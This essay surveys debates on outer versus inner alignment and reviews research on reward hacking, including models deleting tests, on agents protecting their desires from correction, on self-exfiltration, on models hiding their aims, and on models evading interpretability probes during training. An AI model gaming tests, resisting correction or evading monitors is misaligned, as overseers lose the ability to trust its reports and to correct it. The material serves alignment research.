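Byrnes replied that the value of an action depends on what the AI will do next. For example, nobody can judge whether "The" is a good first word without knowing the rest of the AI's sentence. Suppose an action leads to a choice between outcomes worth 1 and −1. The action is worth 1 if the AI will choose the better outcome and −1 if it will choose the worse one.

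One way around this is to let the AI try small, reversible steps and undo any that the oracle rejects. Byrnes accepted that this could work without inner alignment, but said it would work by removing all the intelligence from the AI. The AI would no longer make plans, so it would not need a value function to compare them, and the oracle would in effect be its critic.

In Byrnes's other version, the AI does make plans, and the oracle predicts its behaviour as well as it can without access to its thoughts. An AI with bad goals could then behave innocently until it had a chance to delete the oracle. Its inner alignment would still matter, unless people had some other way to prevent this.

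An AI with a perfect evaluator can do without a learned value function only if it consults the evaluator for every decision. If the evaluator only supplies rewards during training, the AI still has to extrapolate from a limited number of rewards, as KataGo did.

Skade allowed one exception to his main argument: if the evaluator were superhumanly good, the division into outer and inner alignment might make sense. However, he could not think of a case in which the actor-critic picture would still be useful. Go comes close to being one, since any error in a program's estimate of a position is clearly an error in the critic.

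An evaluator has to give the right answer in every case that the agent can reach, but it does not have to be smarter than the agent. The rules of Go, for example, meet this requirement with no intelligence. Even a very intelligent evaluator might fail to meet it when judging which programs to run, because people might reach different conclusions after reflection, and the evaluator would still have to choose between them.

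### A catalogue of failures

Byrnes defended the division with a definition that he had written earlier. Suppose that programmers want an AI to do X, and that their reward depends only on its external behaviour. If training gives them an AI that is trying to do something else, this could have happened in two ways:

- The AI did the wrong thing and received a reward anyway, or did the right thing and received a penalty. Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment.
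- The AI did the right thing for the wrong reasons and received a reward, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and received a penalty. He calls this a failure of inner alignment.

Unlike the definition that started the discussion, this definition depends only on what happened in training, so nobody has to decide what reward a new case would have received. In the comments on Shah's post, Byrnes used it to classify the programmer farms as an inner failure, since the AI never received a reward in training for a change its designers did not want. Skade also called it a sensible breakdown.

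The definition lets us ask where a fault came from. In 2025 people often accused OpenAI's reasoning model o3 of "reward hacking" when it lied or cheated while helping a customer, for example by deleting tests instead of fixing the code. Byrnes pointed out that the model receives no reward while it works for a customer. It may have been rewarded for cheating during training, which would be an outer failure. Or cheating may have been impossible on the training tasks, but training made the model pursue results so ruthlessly that it began cheating later, which would be an inner failure. The customer sees the same deleted tests in either case, but better checks on the training tasks would help only with the outer failure.

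A commenter replied that Anthropic had attributed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training. This made Byrnes more sympathetic to that explanation for o3, but he still objected to calling what the customer saw "reward hacking". A model that deletes the tests when asked to fix some code without cheating is disobeying its instructions rather than exploiting their wording.

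Byrnes limits the definition of outer and inner alignment to rewards based on behaviour. If developers also reward or penalise the AI's thoughts, they can penalise it for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Failing to penalise this is then a fault in the reward, though the problem would otherwise count as an inner failure. Byrnes believes that rewards based only on behaviour will always produce seriously misaligned AI at or above human-level intelligence. He therefore defends the categories mainly for a kind of training he thinks nobody should use for such systems.

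Shah objected on more practical grounds that most failures have mixed causes. If a few rewards out of millions were wrong and the AI also generalised badly, someone has to decide how many wrong rewards make the failure an outer one. He gave his example to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most called it outer misalignment. He then added that the AI had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes only to win people's trust, and almost all of them called this inner misalignment. The second version only adds information to the first, so anyone who thought the second was clearly inner should have thought the first was either inner or ambiguous.

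Some researchers may have treated deliberate deception as a sign of inner misalignment. Byrnes rejects this because an AI with the wrong goals may have a reason to deceive people, wherever those goals came from.

### Looking for the cause

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, tried to make the distinction more precise in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. His first framing concerns an AI that behaves competently but badly in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give this behaviour a high reward, and inner if it would give a low one. Ngo acknowledged that this works best when the new environment is similar to the old one. After a large change, even the people who gave the rewards may have many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, so the distinction becomes unclear. He therefore accepted the point behind Skade's fourth premise, but saw it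 as a reason to improve the definition.

Ngo's next version of the distinction, numbered 1.5, classifies a failure by its main cause. The failure is outer if that cause was incorrect rewards in training, and inner if it was the system's inductive bias. One could measure this by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few rewards would have prevented it, the failure is clearly outer. Ngo expected more inner failures when the new environment was very different from the training environment.

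In his second framing, he defines a goal as something represented inside the network, such as a teammate holding the flag in a video game, that is strongly correlated with the value the system gives to outcomes. A goal is final if this correlation remains after accounting for everything else the system values. A system is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with what people prefer, and the failure is one of outer alignment to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Under this definition, a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

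These two versions need a way to decide which training rewards were wrong, though they do not need a reward for the new case. Suppose developers reward an agent according to the number of building permits because they cannot wait to see the long-run effects of its policies. The rewards cause the agent to favour bad policies, so in principle the failure is outer. But the developers do not know which rewards would have been better, and may not find out for thirty years. Ngo's test is therefore easier to use for explaining such a failure afterwards than for preventing it.

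Research on AI safety still uses the two categories. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment. Specification gaming comes from an incorrect specification. Goal misgeneralisation comes from underspecification, where several goals fit the specification on the training data but differ on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly separates goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, and notes that they can occur together. But it says that underspecification is often a cause of misspecification, and attributes misgeneralisation to a limited amount of training data.

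The same gap in the developers' instructions can therefore count as an outer or an inner alignment problem. This matters little for CoinRun, where everyone agrees that the character should collect the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for such cases, in which the specification is correct. But when nobody has decided what the system should do, it is hard to say whether the specification is incorrect, underspecified or correct as far as it goes.

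### A plan in two steps

Outer and inner alignment can be used to classify failures without forming a plan to prevent them, but some researchers do use them as the two steps of a plan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in an interview that you generally cannot identify one part of a system as outer alignment and another as inner. He mostly uses the terms for a particular strategy, in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want well enough for the purpose, then build a system that has adopted this objective and pursues nothing else.

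Hubinger later redefined the terms in a similar way. He asks developers for a training goal, which describes the model they hope to get, and a training rationale, which explains why their training will produce that model and not another. Outer alignment means finding a reward function that would make a model desirable if the model optimised for it. Inner alignment means finding a rationale for expecting training to produce a model that optimises for that function. Developers who wanted a different kind of model would need a different goal and rationale.

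The first step is very demanding if the model will act in cases that nobody can judge, because the reward function has to be right in those cases too. An example from an earlier discussion of Hubinger's definitions shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose an agent trains in small grid worlds that contain no lava, and the reward function happens to give 100 points for stepping on lava. Judged only on the training worlds, the reward function has no faults. If the agent later walks into lava whenever it can, it agrees perfectly with the reward function, so it passes both tests even though the result is a disaster.

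The commenter who gave this example preferred to define outer alignment as a reward that encourages good behaviour in training, and inner alignment as good behaviour by the trained system in use. Under these definitions, only inner alignment really matters, and a good reward is one way to get it. This is close to Skade's proposal but keeps the old names.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives another example of the difficulty. An AI trained to answer questions correctly might kidnap people and make them ask it easy questions. Its reward function scores answers correctly but does not penalise kidnapping. The post recommends deciding in advance what the reward function has to cover and what the training process should get right on its own.

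A comment on that post proposes a less demanding version of the two-step plan. The reward only has to lead to good outcomes when the particular AI maximises it as well as it can, not when an AI of unlimited ability does. The AI must also try to maximise the reward in new circumstances, but the commenter excludes those where the process that gives the reward does not apply at all. Skade's argument is mainly about these excluded circumstances.

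The same comment points out that a type of failure does not always need its own solution. Developers may be able to limit the harm from an AI with bad goals by monitoring it and restricting what it can do, an approach called AI control. This reduces the danger from inner misalignment but leaves the system misaligned.

Experiments also suggest that the two problems are hard to solve separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 study in which models trained on tasks that rewarded flattery and other minor specification gaming occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, the model cheated just as often with inoculation prompting, so the outer failure remained, but the cheating generalised differently. A developer who treats the reward as a separate problem may therefore miss both the wider effects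 of a small mistake in it and an easy way to limit them.

Byrnes hopes for methods that connect the designers' intentions directly to the AI's goals, and does not want researchers to look for unrelated solutions to outer and inner alignment. His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If developers could recognise an intention to deceive inside the network, they could correct it without first deciding whether the reward or the generalisation was at fault. He also thinks outer and inner alignment are hard to treat as separate problems when an agent wants to seize control of its own reward.

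### Rewards that do not express the goal

Alex Turner rejects the plan for a more basic reason. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that developers need neither a reward function that fully captures what they want nor a system that cares only about that reward. He compares the reward function to a sculptor's chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue.

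Suppose the developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Under the two-step plan, they write a function that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train the AI to seek plans with high estimates. Turner says such an AI cares about high estimates rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the function as well as plans that produce diamonds. The developers have to make the function impossible to fool while training a capable system to try to fool it. He finds this as unwise as building a superintelligent sociopath that only wants to make toasters, then arranging the world so that it can only make them by producing diamonds.

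Turner would try to make the AI care about diamonds directly. For example, training might strengthen a habit of moving towards nearby diamonds, and that habit would then influence the AI's later plans. He points out that people do not get their values by adopting a scoring rule exactly. He believes human values are themselves inner alignment failures, because people come to care about many things other than the reward signals in their brains. Insisting on perfect inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced human values.

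He also notes that nobody has found a suitable objective even for apparently simple tasks, such as copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. He suspects that the search for a perfect objective causes the difficulty, since researchers have failed with simple goals as well as complicated ones. But we would also expect these failures if alignment were hard under any approach, so they do not show that his would be easier.

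Turner's view removes one difficulty in Skade's argument, because a reward that does not have to express the goal does not have to give the right score in cases that nobody can judge. But developers still have to know how the habits the reward strengthens will extend to those cases. An AI that has learned to seek diamonds may have to decide whether a new material with almost the same structure counts as one. To judge a housing policy whose effects nobody has seen, it would need much more complicated values than a habit of approaching diamonds.

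Byrnes endorsed the title of Turner's post, though he could not remember whether he agreed with all of it. They disagree about what to reward. Byrnes argues that, when the reward depends only on behaviour, replacing a reward for X with one that sometimes rewards something else will only make matters worse. Turner points out that trainers often get good results, with both animals and AI, by rewarding steps towards the behaviour they want. Work by Marklund and colleagues partly supports both views. An agent may learn to repeat a rewarded step forever, but potential shaping can reward progress without this danger.

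### What remains of the division

Near the end of the exchange, Skade said that he and Byrnes probably agreed on basically everything. Both thought the catalogue was useful for rewards based on behaviour, and neither wanted to solve its two parts separately. They also agreed that past rewards do not determine the values of new plans.

Skade still wanted to drop the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". He was willing to call the first kind of failure a failure of reward specification, but preferred to say only that something else had gone wrong in the other cases. He compared giving those cases a special name to having one name for every problem in landing someone on the moon except deliberately steering the rocket in the wrong direction. Most of the difficulty would be in the group of problems that the name didn't describe well. Byrnes has kept the terms in his introductory series,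 which he revised in January 2026.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger also kept outer and inner alignment separate, but he redefined them. Outer alignment is now the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, when nobody can obtain the true answers. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well in situations people cannot check. Both problems concern missing feedback, since solving the first would help people supply more of it and solving the second would help a system do well without it.

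In November 2025, Hubinger thought that researchers had not yet really encountered the outer alignment problem and had encountered only an easy form of the inner one. Models had pretended to share their developers' aims, but they had often described their plans openly in their written reasoning, so people could detect the failure and test remedies. He expected later models to hide their own aims better. He worried most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because it may reward a system for acquiring resources and influence. At the beginning of 2024 he had put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent, and he still considered it the most serious threat he had listed.

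He recommends work on both problems. Better oversight would let people judge more of what a system does. Developers could also build models with known faults, study how these generalise, and use the results to predict the behaviour of models they cannot check. The two kinds of work depend on each other, because people need to know which cases their oversight will miss before they can decide where a system has to generalise well. For a building policy, for example, assistants might help an overseer find a neglected study today, but the system would have to use its learned values to judge effects that no study can predict. For programs that might be conscious, people would first have to decide what they wanted the system to value, or at least how it should find out what to value.

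## When reward should go on correcting the value function

Under Byrnes's definition, inner alignment improves whenever the critic predicts reward more accurately. Suppose an agent could hack its own computer to set its reward to the maximum. A critic that predicted reward perfectly would value this plan very highly, and the agent would carry it out. If the critic instead gave the plan a low value, it would be wrong about the reward, and the agent would count as inner-misaligned.

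To escape this dilemma, Byrnes judges each update to the critic by whether it brings the critic's value closer to the one the designers intended. Suppose the designers would value the break-in at −1, the critic currently values it at 0, and it would earn a reward of 10. An update that raises the critic's value to 2 reduces its error in predicting reward from 10 to 8, but increases its distance from the designers' value from 1 to 3, so Byrnes counts the update as bad. With ordinary mistakes, such as overrating a losing move in chess, the same correction passes both tests.

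This standard doesn't tell developers how to prevent the bad updates, and Byrnes says that someone still has to work that out. Where the designers have no settled view, as with programs that might be conscious, they cannot sort the updates into good and bad.

The timing of an update also matters. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It learns to want the button pressed and may try to seize it. The agent may also understand that short-circuiting the wire behind the wall would give it the reward. But it judges that plan with its current critic, which assigns a high value to a working button, and the plan would destroy the button. If the agent ever did short-circuit the wire, the reward would update the critic, and the agent would want to do it again.

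A commenter thought this balance was delicate, because a slightly smarter agent might come to care about something closer to the reward itself. Byrnes replied that people don't get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. His reply depends on the critic learning only from rewards the agent has received. Some model-based methods also train the critic on imagined outcomes and predicted rewards, and an agent trained that way could learn to value the short circuit before ever trying it.

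### Too much correction and too little

Byrnes developed this into a general account in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), which distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala learns a fact but wants the same things as before, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it acquires a desire. In an actor-critic agent, the world model learns the facts, and reward shapes the desires by updating the critic, which Byrnes calls sculpting.

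The longer this sculpting continues, the more closely the agent's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward depends on people's approval, the agent may learn to want approval by any means, and may kidnap people's families to force them to approve. This is specification gaming. Byrnes now attributes it to updates that make the agent's desires worse, and attributes goal misgeneralisation to updates that never happened.

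With too little sculpting, the agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, its training environment and perhaps even the random seed. Byrnes calls this path-dependence. It makes the agent harder to predict than one that maximised its reward, since people could at least read that agent's reward function and think about which strategies would score well. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and worries more about how the agent will extend its concepts to new cases.

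An agent may also limit how much reward changes its value function. People who never smoke because they don't want to become addicted never receive the reward that would make them want cigarettes. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Some people with an addiction take a drug such as naltrexone, which changes the reward they would get. An AI might be able to change its own learning rate, which is much easier than changing a person's brain by surgery. An agent with good desires can use such methods to keep a flawed reward from corrupting them, which helps its designers, but an agent with bad desires can use the same methods to keep people from correcting it.

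Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their desires by default. For example, a man leading a long nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. This tendency is strong but not certain, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. A commenter doubted that this exception would apply to far more intelligent systems, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of preserving them.

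The same commenter pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once, so there may be no safe middle amount of sculpting. For example, the report-writing assistant's critic may have learned from readers' mistakes to value reports that readers believe over reports that are true. It may also have received no rewards for decisions about which programs to run. More ratings from the same readers would make the first problem worse without helping with the second.

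### Why early stopping is not enough

One possible remedy for too much sculpting is to stop updating the critic after a certain time. Statisticians use this method, called early stopping, when a model learns a simple, true pattern before it starts to fit the noise in its data. It would prevent specification gaming only if the critic learned what the designers want before it learned the flaws in the reward, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect this order.

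Suppose the report-writing assistant's critic is again a weighted sum of truth and belief. Both weights start at 0, and readers misjudge a few claims. Claims that are true and believed raise both weights equally, while the misjudged claims shift weight from truth to belief. The weight on truth therefore never exceeds the weight on belief, so whenever training stops, the critic won't score a true claim that the reader doubts above a false one that the reader believes.

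Early stopping would help if the critic already had good values. If it started with a weight of 1 on truth and 0 on belief, and 2 per cent of the ratings were mistaken as before, its weight on truth would still be about 0.9 after 100 claims. Stopping early preserves what the critic started with, so developers need some other way to give it good values first.

Developers who use RLHF already limit how far training can change a language model, because the reward model is reliable only on familiar kinds of answers. Byrnes considers this a separate matter, because such limits apply to behaviour and he is concerned with desires, which people can have without acting on them. For example, a person can want to visit Paris for years and never plan a trip. Byrnes also thinks that future agents will need to use untried strategies, if only to compete with dangerous AIs, and that a limit on unfamiliar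 behaviour would prevent this.

He therefore looks for ways to block some updates and allow others. A critic should keep learning from a rating by someone who knows the facts, but not from one by a reader the assistant has deceived. The two kinds of rating are difficult to tell apart during training.

### Learning from each new case

Byrnes argues that if an agent never stops learning, new cases don't stay unfamiliar for long. Once the agent tries something new, it receives a reward for it, and the critic can correct its estimate.

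Suppose the critic values a harmful act at 1 and a harmless one at 0.5, but the harmful act really earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent has to try the harmful act seven times before its value falls below 0.5. This is acceptable if the harm is a spilled drink. But if the agent releases a plague, copies itself onto computers that its developers don't control, or rewrites its own reward function even once, correcting the critic afterwards may be too late.

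Byrnes recognises such irreversible acts as an exception, along with situations the agent avoids on purpose. Another exception is when the reward is missing or wrong. An agent can make thirty decisions about building policy, and become familiar with making them, before anyone tells it how the first one turned out. If it breaks a rule and nobody notices, it learns from the reward that breaking the rule was fine.

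The first two framings in Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* assume that training ends before people use the system. The third, which he describes as fairly speculative, considers continual learning, where rewards continue during use and what matters is how easily they change the system's goals. The goals might change quickly, because a very capable AI would need few examples to learn. But they might also be hard to change, because an AI penalised for some act may learn only that people are likely to catch that act, and still want to do it when nobody is watching. People also learn quickly from experience, yet some of their desires, such as the desire to survive, persist despite a great deal of punishment.

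If a system whose goals change easily causes a disaster, Ngo calls this an online outer alignment failure, because better rewards during use would have prevented it. If the system's goals resist change, the cause is either the rewards from earlier training or the system's inductive bias.

He leaves open whether "easily" means 10 updates or 100,000, but suggests Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings for anyone who needs a boundary. In a low-stakes setting, the system can cause a catastrophe only by misbehaving many times, so feedback has time to change its goals. In a high-stakes setting, the system could start a catastrophe in a handful of steps, for example by disabling people's control over its training, so even very good feedback would probably come too late.

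Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on how quickly harm builds up compared with how quickly feedback arrives. In building policy, no single decision does much damage and each takes years to carry out, but the results arrive so late that the agent could make many more bad decisions before the first correction.

Ngo prefers to ask how robust an agent's goals are, because Christiano's distinction requires predicting how the AI will affect the world. He thinks Christiano's version is more useful for deciding when to monitor an AI or shut it down. One commenter objected that an AI capable of secretly escaping could also secretly cancel any unwelcome update. Another noted that Ngo describes learning as something that happens to the AI, but the AI may respond to the prospect of being changed.

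### Generalising before or after the reward

So far the reward function has been fixed, and the critic has extended it to new cases. Byrnes describes another possibility, in which part of the reward function is learned and does some of the generalising before the function outputs a reward.

His example is a large spider. A person's genes can build a simple detector that produces a negative reward when a spider is in view, but not one for a spider that the person only has reason to believe is nearby. At first this doesn't matter, because the critic extends its low value from the visible spider to the hidden one. But each time the person thinks of a hidden spider, no negative reward follows, so the critic learns that hidden spiders are harmless, and the person would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. If the critic's estimate starts at −1, the reward is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1,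 the estimate rises to about −0.35 after ten such occasions and −0.1 after twenty-two.

If a learned part of the reward function detects what visible and hidden spiders have in common and produces a negative reward for both, the critic has nothing to unlearn. This works only if the learned part does not update when no spider is in view. Byrnes thinks human compassion works in a similar way. In his theory, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings while those people are physically present, and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. We can then care about a friend who is far away without unlearning that care each time the friend's suffering does us no harm.

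Byrnes illustrates this with a supernatural being who offers to give someone's spouse a cup of bubble tea in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out, but he expects most people to refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour has no such reaction to harm that nobody detects. A commenter thought that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would accept even the worst offers, and that fear of being caught explains much of ordinary good behaviour. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such motivation is possible.

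A reward model fits much of this description, because it extends people's judgements to new cases and produces a reward that the critic learns from as if it were real. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the ordinary agent unlearned going to the green square after the caregiver left, just as the critic learned that hidden spiders were harmless. A reward model prevented the agent's unlearning.

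The drawback is that nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes. A real reward can correct an error in the critic, but when the error is in the reward model, every reward it produces reinforces the error. This is why the agent with a poorly trained reward model kept walking in loops, and it may be why the fear of harmless spiders persists.

Most reward models for chatbots also score only the text of an answer, whereas a person's reaction to a hidden spider depends on what the person believes. So although a reward model generalises before the reward, it usually doesn't do so in the way Byrnes has in mind.

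Moving the generalisation from the critic to a reward model also changes how people classify a failure. Byrnes calls it an inner failure when a critic wrongly extends a correct reward to a new case, but if a reward model makes the same mistake and the critic copies it, the failure counts as outer. Developers can test a reward model on its own and freeze it before the agent starts learning, but they still need to know the right answer to tell whether it has generalised well.

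### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes wants researchers to study rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. In the report-writing example, such a reward could settle the choice between truth and the reader's belief. If developers could tell from the assistant's network that it thinks a claim is false, they could give the claim a reward of 0 even if the reader was convinced. They could do this for a thirty-year forecast without waiting to see whether it comes true. This would give the assistant a reason to be honest, though an honest forecast can still be wrong. Rewards that depend on thoughts are also not necessarily safer. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes an AI more dangerous.

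A well-known objection to this kind of training, which Yudkowsky made in 2022, is that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique", because developers would lose the tool they need for finding out what an AI is doing.

Byrnes accepts the objection for ordinary language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) argues that an agent with a separate world model and critic would avoid the most direct form of the problem. The detector reads the world model, which holds the agent's beliefs, but the reward updates only the critic, which holds the agent's desires. Training therefore doesn't directly reshape the beliefs to fool the detector.

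Byrnes soon added a correction. If the agent happens to think of a deceptive plan that the detector misses, and the plan earns a reward, the agent will use it more often. It might also learn such plans gradually, starting with ones that the detector partly misses. Byrnes still considers the approach worth studying, but says it may not work. He thinks that people, too, learn to avoid setting off their own reactions. Someone who finds other people's anger overwhelming may unconsciously learn not to react to it, while still knowing that a person is angry.

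Researchers have tested thought-dependent rewards on language models, usually with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) reviews this work and concludes that blanket objections to it are too strong. It draws heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues, who point out that standard reinforcement learning on language models does not send gradients through the reward. The reward determines only how strongly to reinforce each answer, so training cannot directly adjust the activations that the probe reads. This argument resembles Byrnes's and has the same gap, since training can still reinforce answers that the probe happens to miss.

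Taufeeque and colleagues did find models that escaped it. But when the penalties for deception and for moving away from the original model were large enough, they got honest models that passed as many programming tests as models with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they studied. In another study covered by the review, a probe that was only about 80 per cent accurate eliminated reward hacking on programming problems in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

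Other results are less reassuring. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe did not detect, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe. No honest policy could have earned a high reward in that experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe can stop working even when nobody trains against it. They measured how well general deception probes separated honest from dishonest answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After ordinary reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded cheating, the score fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on that task still scored 1.00, so the model still represented the cheating, but differently.

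Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes using probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One set of probes flags doubtful claims, the model withdraws or corrects them, and other probes score the result to provide the reward. According to the review, the trained model, when run with the probes, was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original, and the probes remained useful as a monitor. To stop changes in the model from misleading the probes, the researchers applied them to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. This precaution was sensible, but it made the reward depend on the text and on the frozen copy's reaction to it. The method was therefore closer to using a reward model than to rewarding the trained model's own thoughts.

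The review recommends that developers who train on one measure of alignment hold out other measures with different weaknesses to check the result. Developers could do this for hallucinations, since people can look up many of the facts. For an assistant's beliefs about rents in thirty years, they would have to assume that a probe trained on checkable claims also works on forecasts, which is another extrapolation.

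### Setting a desire directly

Developers could also edit the critic directly instead of using reward to change it. In the weighted sum, they would set the weight on truth to 1 and the weight on belief to 0. If ratings then continued to update the critic, readers' mistakes would gradually undo the edit, so developers would also have to limit later updates.

Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023, a year after John Wentworth proposed a similar one. In Byrnes's version, developers find the concept of human flourishing in the agent's world model and give it a very high value in the critic. They then stop updating the critic, or more realistically make sure that this desire never fades and that no other desire becomes as strong. Wentworth expects an AI's beliefs and desires to be mixed together in one learned structure, which would make it harder to know what to edit.

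Finding the right concept is difficult. Developers could show the agent videos and record which parts of its network become active when someone says "human flourishing", but those parts might represent the concept of a person saying those words. Byrnes suggests further tests of when the parts are active and what they connect to. He chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because, to find the agent's concept of being sincerely helpful, developers would have to record its network while it was being sincerely helpful, and they cannot tell from its behaviour when it is.

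The agent also needs other desires. If it valued only flourishing, it would have to work out, every time its battery ran low, that recharging would eventually help people flourish. Byrnes thinks real agents need to learn direct values for useful steps like recharging, so some updates to the critic have to continue. He hopes these values would stay weaker than the main desire, but admits that the agent might reflect on its life and decide to pursue them instead.

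When he published the plan, Byrnes said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future. He has since become more pessimistic, mainly because the edited concept may change as the agent learns. For instance, an AI devoted to human flourishing might prevent people from using technology to become slightly different from human.

Experiments with language models have tested a less direct way of shaping values before later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before the usual alignment training, trained them on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and still generalise to different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This method deliberately uses the path-dependence that Byrnes describes. It also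 reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses related work by Tice and colleagues, who found that training on documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that documents about aligned AI might make them behave better. None of these studies edited a critic or protected a desire from later updates, so they support setting values early more than locking them in.

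### Training on a wider range of cases

The remaining proposal is to train the system on a wider range of cases, so that it has fewer to extrapolate to. Seth Herd, who used to build neural networks as models of the brain, recommends this in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026). He gives the example of teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. It may fail on one with two or six, and is more likely to fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. Herd thinks training an AI as a chatbot and expecting it to run the world well is like expecting the network to recognise that wooden fork.

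He suggests training on the kinds of decisions people worry about most. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the AI should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the AI realises that it could influence people so that the world ran in a way almost everyone would prefer. Developers would also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. Similar variation in simulated rooms has helped flying robots navigate real ones. These scenarios could be a small part of training, so they might add little to its cost.

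Giving rewards in simulated cases deals with some of the irreversible acts that continual learning cannot. For example, developers can reward an AI for refusing to escape in a simulation, because they don't need to see what happens after a real escape to decide that it should refuse. Adding more cases doesn't help where nobody knows the right reward, because developers would only be guessing what reward to give.

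Herd warns that the training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a system that reasons well. Suppose developers train an AI to seek power ruthlessly, then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never do so. He expects a strong reasoner to decide it had been mistaken about its goals. He thinks milder conflicts of this kind are likely by default, because developers also train their models to solve hard problems and keep users engaged.

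A commenter said that Anthropic had apparently done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising when someone was testing it. Herd had assumed that this happened by accident, and called it really bad news for alignment in general. A model trained on the most important decisions may behave well in later tests because it recognises them. Developers could leave those decisions out of training to keep the tests fair, but they would then have to rely on extrapolation for the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm.
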